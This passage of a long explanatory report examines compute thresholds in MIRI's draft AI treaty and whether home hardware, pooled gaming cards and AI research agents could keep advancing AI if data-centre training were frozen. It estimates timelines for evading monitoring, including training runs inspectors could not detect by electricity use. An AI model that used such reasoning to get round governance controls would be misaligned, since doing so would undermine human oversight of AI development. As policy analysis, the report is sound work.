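| RTX 5070 Ti (16 GB) | 91 or 181 | 81 |
| RTX 5070 (12 GB) | 129 or 257 | 107 |
| Mac Studio (512 GB) | far more than 3 | 3 |
| Mac Studio (96 GB) | far more than 14 | 14 |
| H100 (80 GB) | 17 | 17 |
| B300 (288 GB) | 7 | 5 |

Gaming cards have two numbers in the first column because they have two 16-bit speeds, depending on how precisely they keep the running sum. The draft's formula mentions only the precision of the numbers being multiplied, so it seems most natural to use the faster speed, which gives the smaller number. RTX 5090s then reach the two limits at almost the same number of cards. Forty of them have exactly 1,280 gigabytes of memory.

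Hardly any gamer would come close to the memory limit. Forty RTX 5090s would have cost $80,000 at launch and would draw 23 kilowatts at full load. The four cards that Chung and Du used to train a 27-billion-parameter model have 10% of the permitted memory, and Osman's eight RTX 3090s have 15%.

Geerling's cluster of four Mac Studios had 1,536 gigabytes of unified memory, and the four on which Ziskind ran Kimi K3 had 2,048. If unified memory counted, both clusters would belong in a declared facility, although their arithmetic speed is a small fraction of the limit. Four Macs with 256 gigabytes each, enough to run Muse Spark Open at 4 bits, would stay below the memory limit.

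It is unclear whether this memory counts. The amended definition refers to "accelerator memory", which could include a Mac's shared memory because the graphics chip uses it. But MIRI's explanation of the change refers to high-bandwidth memory. If the limit covers only that type, no number of gaming cards or Macs would reach it.

On the broad reading, an office with 81 16-gigabyte Mac laptops would exceed the memory limit, because chips in one place count as a set even if nobody has connected them. So would a gaming café with 107 RTX 5070s, or a shop with 41 RTX 5090s in its stockroom. MIRI presumably does not want inspectors in any of these places. The annex could avoid this by exempting devices below a certain speed. The version on If Anyone Builds It has a partial model for such a rule, under which governments would monitor only chip sales above one H100-equivalent. A single RTX 5090 counts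 as less than half of that.

### The case for higher limits

Some critics think the limits are much stricter than the danger requires. One pointed out online that the largest training runs use about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and have not caused a catastrophe. Sixteen H100s running at half their 16-bit speed would need almost 2,000 years to do that much computation. The critic suggested allowing clusters of up to 64 H100s.

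MIRI's side replies that the limit on clusters follows from the 10²⁴ FLOP limit on training, which is deliberately far below the frontier. A cluster of 64 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in six months. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether 10²⁴ FLOP is the right threshold for a ban. MIRI says that nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs, and compares this uncertainty to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance.

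In choosing 10²⁴ FLOP, MIRI also allowed for better training methods, because it expected the treaty to take effect one or two years later, when the same computation would produce a more capable model. At Epoch AI's estimated rate of improvement, a 10²⁴ FLOP run today would match one of about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year ago. That is more than Scher and colleagues, in a 2026 conference version of their paper, estimate for DeepSeek-R1 (4 × 10²⁴) or OpenAI's larger open-weight model, gpt-oss-120B (5 × 10²⁴).

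The treaty would mainly burden universities and small companies, not people at home. A laboratory with three servers of eight H100s each would have to register them, and could not train a new model of INTELLECT-1's size without two inspectors, foreign or domestic, in the building. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would give up some beneficial AI, impose costs on industry, risk leaks of sensitive information and create some openings for authoritarian abuse, but they consider the alternative worse.

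### The case for lower limits

Other objections suggest that a limit of 16 H100-equivalents per cluster is too high. The most serious is that algorithms are improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. To give the same protection, the limit would have to fall as fast, to about 5 H100-equivalents after one year and 0.6 after three. Two or three RTX 5090s would exceed the three-year limit. If the computation needed falls sixfold each year, as Epoch AI estimates, they would exceed the limit after two years. Scher and colleagues conclude that without further measures, any inspection system short of a draconian one would last only a few years, because ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous.

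Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Such jumps could leave governments less time to adjust the limits than a steady decline would.

For this reason the draft also requires members to control or ban research on more efficient training methods, faster AI chips and decentralized training that could produce superintelligence outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce this because few people have the necessary skills. They estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 researchers. But they acknowledge that a project to find a new kind of AI might involve only a few people using commonly available hardware. The limit of 16 therefore depends on a research ban that is harder to verify than the limit.

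Yudkowsky and Soares set a stricter limit of eight advanced chips in their book. *Article II*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes 16 as twice the book's "clearly-safe" limit and probably still safe for some time. With eight H100s, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take four years instead of two. Nineteen RTX 5090s would exceed this lower limit at their faster speed, and two large Mac Studios would exceed the memory limit if MIRI halved that as well. The treaty's technical body could later lower the limit to eight, but it would then have to find clusters even smaller than the ones MIRI already doubts it could find reliably.

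Neither number restricts what people do with existing models. Scher and colleagues justified this by saying that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. They warned that if models that capable appeared, governments would have to control inference as well, which would be more invasive. Their judgment is already out of date for home hardware, because Qwen3.8 27B, which runs on a single RTX 5090, is roughly level with the frontier of December 2025. A treaty signed now would leave stronger models in private hands than those MIRI considered.

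### Other proposals and current law

Before MIRI's proposal, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published a draft treaty in 2023 whose main provision was a worldwide cap on the computation used in a training run. The physicist Anthony Aguirre suggested a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Laws in the European Union and California also use computation thresholds, but they impose extra duties on developers whose models exceed them rather than banning the models.

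The table shows how long it would take to reach each threshold, using MIRI's assumptions of 8-bit operations at half of peak speed.

| Threshold | FLOP | Effect | 16 H100s | One RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, monitoring | 10²² | Approval and inspection | 7.3 days | 1.5 years |
| MIRI, ban | 10²⁴ | Prohibition | 2 years | 150 years |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Extra safety duties | 20 years | 1,500 years |
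| California | 10²⁶ | Transparency and incident reports | 200 years | 15,000 years |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | Prohibition | 2,000 years | 150,000 years |

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, GPT-5 is above the European threshold but below the Californian one.

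People who fine-tune models at home are far from either. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Reaching that threshold for gpt-oss-20b would take an RTX 5090 about 28 years.

Neither law limits how many chips anyone may own. The nearest American precedent for a rule on clusters was President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required owners to report clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. That threshold is about 100,000 H100-equivalents, more than 6,000 times MIRI's limit. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

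## Could home computers keep AI advancing if data centres were frozen?

A government could go beyond capping training runs and stop all large-scale training in data centres. Home computers would then become the main place to develop new models. Suppose such a freeze began in December 2026. Published weights would stay in circulation, people could keep their devices and use them as they liked, and companies could still run finished models for customers. AI would advance only if someone produced a model better than the best one available when the freeze began.

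People at home could try to keep AI advancing by pooling their computers to pre-train a new model or by post-training published ones. They could also run small experiments to find better training methods, and leave some of that research to AI agents.

### Pre-training on pooled computers

Epoch AI calculates that a network running at Folding@home's peak speed could do about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. This figure is speed multiplied by time, so it assumes that every chip runs at full speed without a pause and that exchanging data takes no time.

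Frontier models need more compute than that, but less than outsiders used to think. A common estimate for training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Folding@home would need 6.5 years for that at its peak speed. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that his colleague Sam McCandlish added that some took considerably less. At its peak speed, Folding@home would need 16 months for 10²⁶ FLOP.

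That figure includes post-training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. But "most" does not rule out larger models. Another participant, Vladimir Nesov, uses a guess of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest models. McCandlish also believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so developers who know only the published methods would probably need more computation for the same result.

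Real pools use far less than their full computing power. Pluralis-8B's gaming cards reached 20% of peak speed, and Epoch AI extrapolates a sixfold loss for 10,000 copies of a model. Together, these losses would cut the network's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to about 7 × 10²³, only one and a half times the compute used to train Covenant-72B. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 39 years.

However, just 12,000 RTX 5090s would match Folding@home's peak speed. If people contributed 4 million average gaming cards for eight hours a day, the pool would be more than 20 times as fast. With the same losses, it could finish the run in 1.8 years.

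Nobody has shown how to train one model on so many cards. A dense model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would have about 900 billion parameters, by the rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter. Each copy would need more than 14 terabytes of memory during training, which would take about 1,800 cards with 8 gigabytes each. Pluralis limited its latest large run to about 60 outside machines at a time.

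### Post-training published models

Post-training looks more promising for home computers, because companies have already done the pre-training and much of the remaining work is easy to split across machines. It can also make a model much more capable. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

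Radar Digital gives further scores from the same index, which Anthropic compiles from several tests. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pre-training losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 had a better pre-training loss than o3 but scored only 137. The evaluation settings varied, so differences of a few points may mean little, but this variation hardly explains o3's 22-point lead over GPT-4o. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found that progress had sped up on three of four capability measures, and that reasoning models drove the change.

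A large home pool could do a lot of this kind of training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned from 5.3 million answers. If 10,000 RTX 5090s ran Qwen3.8 27B, each generating 1,000 tokens per second across several requests, they could produce that many 10,000-token answers in about an hour and a half. It might take a few hours once the growing key-value caches slowed them down. Adjusting the weights would take another 8.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or twelve days on a hundred of the cards at 40% of their peak speed.

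LoRA would solve much of the download problem that INTELLECT-2's contributors faced, because after each round they would need only the latest correction to the model rather than the whole model. For an 8-billion-parameter model at rank 16, the correction is about 88 megabytes, which takes about seven seconds to download at 100 megabits per second.

Home computers would probably achieve less than the arithmetic implies. GPT-4o had not learned to reason at length before answering, so OpenAI had a lot to gain by training a similar model to do so. Today's open models have already been through extensive reinforcement learning, which is why INTELLECT-2 improved so little on its starting point. Reinforcement learning also works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding.

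Home developers would also start from behind, so their first improvements would only close the gap between open-weight models and the frontier. Training on the answers of companies' online models might help them catch up but would not take them past the frontier. Even a large pool of home computers would therefore be more likely to produce the best model for one kind of problem than a model that is better at everything.

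### Better methods from small experiments

Better training methods would help with both pre-training and post-training. Estimates of how quickly methods improve differ widely, partly because they measure different things.

The lowest common estimate is that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. It is based on the pre-training of language models between 2012 and 2023. Epoch AI's sixfold estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows this formula:

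score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Putting every model on one scale lets researchers compare how much computation older and newer models needed to reach the same capability. The weakness is that a single number has to represent all of a model's abilities.

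An informal analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 gave a much higher estimate of almost 60-fold a year. It tracked the least training computation used to reach each score on Artificial Analysis' index. The rates for individual scores ranged from twofold to almost 30,000-fold, with a median of 16-fold. A critic took this range as a sign that the method was unreliable. The analyst's own forecast was about 20-fold, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2 and 200.

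Even if the 60-fold estimate is right, it describes how fast followers catch up. They can learn from a stronger model's answers, and they already know the capability is possible. Neither advantage would help anyone surpass the best existing model, so the lower estimates are better guides to progress during a freeze.

But those estimates may be too high as well, because they come from a period when training budgets were growing about fourfold a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the progress depended on that growth. An earlier estimate had methods becoming 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers removed improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same loss. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the computation needed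 by less than a factor of ten, and others described in the literature added less than another factor of ten. For small models, then, the efficiency of methods grew less than 100-fold in eleven years, or about 1.5-fold a year.

Most of the remaining progress came from two changes that save more computation as training runs grow. The larger was the switch from the LSTM, an earlier design that reads text strictly in sequence, to the transformer. The LSTM needed 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Testing both only on the easier target would have understated the transformer's advantage.

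The other change was a better balance between model size and training data. Research that Kaplan led in 2020 had recommended too little data, partly because it relied on small models. Developers corrected this after later experiments, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction made training 3.7 times as efficient by 2023. Home researchers would be prone to the same kind of mistake and less able to discover it.

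Improvements that show up in small experiments seem to carry over to larger models. In Gundlach and colleagues' tests, a modern transformer kept about the same advantage over an early one at every size tested. But the largest of these models had only 29 million parameters, so applying the result to a model with hundreds of billions is a long extrapolation.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to illustrate how an algorithm's benefit can depend on the scale of the training run. A mixture-of-experts design might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. An RTX 5090 running at 40% of its peak speed would take two weeks to complete the smaller run. A home researcher might well dismiss a 10% gain, especially if each comparison took that long.

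Davidson nevertheless thinks the effect is small for AI companies, because they probably measure their progress every few months and their training runs do not grow much in that time. In his example, a yearly gain of about 3-fold shrinks to 2.5-fold if computing power stays constant. But a freeze would reduce researchers' computing power, from clusters of a hundred thousand chips to single cards and slow pools of them, so the correction would have to be larger.

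The progress of 2026 also depended on large clusters. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) report that OpenAI's pre-training loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes a very large part of the general acceleration to more efficient use of computation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests a more ordinary explanation for OpenAI's jump, which is that two years of research produced results at the same time and OpenAI then used computing power it had not been putting into larger pre-training runs.

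Companies keep many of these methods secret, so employees who took their knowledge elsewhere after a freeze could produce a one-time gain. Nesov guesses that the new methods of 2026 cut the computation needed for pre-training to about a third. Existing ideas could also keep progress going for a while. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) guesses that AI progress would slow two to three years after growth in computing power did. A sudden freeze would probably slow progress sooner, because it would also take away the machines on which researchers test their ideas.

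### AI agents that do research at home

Hobbyists use "autoresearch" to mean a loop in which an AI agent changes a program, runs a short experiment, keeps the change if the result improves, and tries again. AI agents produced both Dan Woods's program for running a huge model on a laptop and Chung and Du's methods for training on one gaming card. In both cases the agent made better use of limited hardware, but the model it worked on came from a company.

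If each of these experiments takes five minutes and the agent writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning between runs, a gaming card generating 75 tokens per second could complete about 150 a day. This ignores the time needed to swap the agent's model and the experiment in and out of memory. The experiments don't need fast connections between cards, as training a single model would, so 12,000 cards could run almost two million a day.

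But each experiment would be tiny. Five minutes on an RTX 5090 at 40% of its peak speed is about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, and a frontier run of 10²⁶ FLOP is four billion times as large. The agents would have to retest their best ideas in larger and larger runs to find out which still helped, and a pool of home computers could do very few of those runs.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible, shows both the promise and the limits of small experiments. Contestants have kept setting records since May 2024, but later records have brought smaller gains. The contest runs on eight H100s, which is more than most home researchers have. Its results also reveal little about how many ideas failed, because they include only the successful ones.

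Even at companies with huge clusters, AI progress speeds up less than research work does. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that by early 2026 AI tools had made research engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Part of the reason is that experiments still need computing power, which would be far scarcer for researchers using home computers.

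Home researchers would also be limited by the judgement of their AI agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at choosing goals. An agent with poor judgement wastes experiments, which hurts a home researcher more than a company with spare chips. If the freeze also ended online access to the best models, home researchers would have to rely on weaker agents.

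AI's contribution may have grown since early 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been up to October 2025. METR thinks AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

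In the comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's progress sped up because of large-scale reinforcement learning, and that OpenAI got the same benefit a year earlier. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company had just introduced reasoning models and coding agents were too weak to explain the change. If so, Anthropic's speed-up is weaker evidence that agents could replace large clusters.

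### How long a frontier-scale run would take

The table estimates when a home pool could finish a run equivalent to 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods. The slow case uses the speed of the Pluralis-8B run, although the company's own data-centre machines supplied more than half of that run's computing power. The other two cases assume that the pools run at 20% of their peak speed and that decentralization slows them by a further factor of six.

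| | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | Pluralis-8B's machines | Folding@home's peak speed | 4 million average gaming cards, eight hours a day |
| Useful speed (FLOP per second) | 8.8 × 10¹⁵ | 8.1 × 10¹⁶ | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| Length of the run with today's methods | 360 years | 39 years | 1.8 years |
| Yearly gain from better methods | 1.5-fold | 3-fold | 6-fold |
| Earliest finish | 15 years | 4.3 years | 1.2 years |

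The last row assumes that the pool starts at the best moment. If a run would take R years today and methods improve by a factor of g each year, then after waiting w years it takes:

R ÷ gʷ years

Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year's delay shortens the run by more than a year. The best run therefore lasts 1 ÷ ln(g) years, where g is the yearly gain. That is about two and a half years for a 1.5-fold gain and eleven months for a threefold one. In the middle case, the pool would wait 3.4 years and then train for eleven months.

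For pools of the size that people have assembled, the yearly gain from better methods matters most. With the middle pool, the run would finish after 2.9 years if the yearly gain were sixfold, 9 years if it were 1.5-fold, and 39 years if there were no gain. At a threefold yearly gain, a pool ten times as large would save about two years, and removing the sixfold loss from decentralization would save 1.6 years. Aiming for the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of Grok 4 instead of 10²⁶ would add a year and a half.

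Only the fast pool could finish within two years regardless of how much methods improved. It is also the least realistic of the three cases, because it needs as many machines as Folding@home counted during the COVID-19 pandemic and a way to make them all work on one model. The middle case is optimistic too, since it assumes methods would keep improving threefold a year without large clusters. Gundlach and colleagues' results for small models suggest that home researchers could manage something closer to 1.5-fold.

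A model from such a run would only match most of the Claude models of 2026. The middle pool would need another year to match a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and longer to surpass it.

### If gaming chips or research were restricted too

The estimates so far assume a constant number of gaming cards. If manufacturers kept selling them at about the recent rate, the total speed of the world's gaming cards would grow by roughly 30% in the first year, after subtracting discarded cards. If sales stopped, the stock might shrink by 10% a year. The next table applies these rates to the three pools, assuming that each pool grows or shrinks with the stock of cards. "Methods frozen" means that nobody finds better methods.

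| Years until the pool finishes | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of cards, methods improve | 15 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| New cards on sale, methods improve | 9 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| No new cards, methods improve | 19 | 4.7 | 1.3 |
| New cards on sale, methods frozen | 17 | 9 | 1.5 |
| No new cards, methods frozen | never | never | 2.0 |

In the middle case, stopping the sale of gaming cards would delay the run by about a year, while freezing methods would delay it by more than five years. If both happened, the two smaller pools could never finish the run. A pool that loses a tenth of its cards each year can do only about nine and a half years' worth of work in total, measured at its original speed, and the middle pool would need 39 years' worth.

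Growth of 30% a year is also hard to sustain, since each year's sales would have to be larger or the cards faster. But if a freeze led manufacturers to give cards more memory, that might help more than this calculation suggests, because memory determines how many machines have to share each copy of a model.

These estimates show why MIRI's draft treaty restricts research as well as computing power. MIRI admits it is gambling that secret research would not make unmonitored training runs, which are below 10²² FLOP, dangerous. If secret research made training methods three times as efficient each year, it would take a little over eight years for a run of 10²² FLOP to match a run of 10²⁶ FLOP using today's methods. It would take about five years at sixfold a year and almost 23 at 1.5-fold.

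Plan A, another proposed international agreement, would instead make new training methods public because, according to backslashN, inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. backslashN thinks Anthropic's disclosure undermines this reasoning, because frontier models need less computing power than the plan's supporters assumed. Nesov replies that this depends on how much computation the more dangerous capabilities take. Published methods would clearly help home pools, which could use discoveries they lacked the machines to make.

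MIRI argues that a research ban could be enforced because few people have the necessary skills. That scarcity would matter less if AI agents could do the research, and MIRI notes that widespread access to such agents would make its restrictions harder to verify. An agent running five-minute experiments on a gaming card uses no more power than someone playing a game, so inspectors could not find it by its electricity use.
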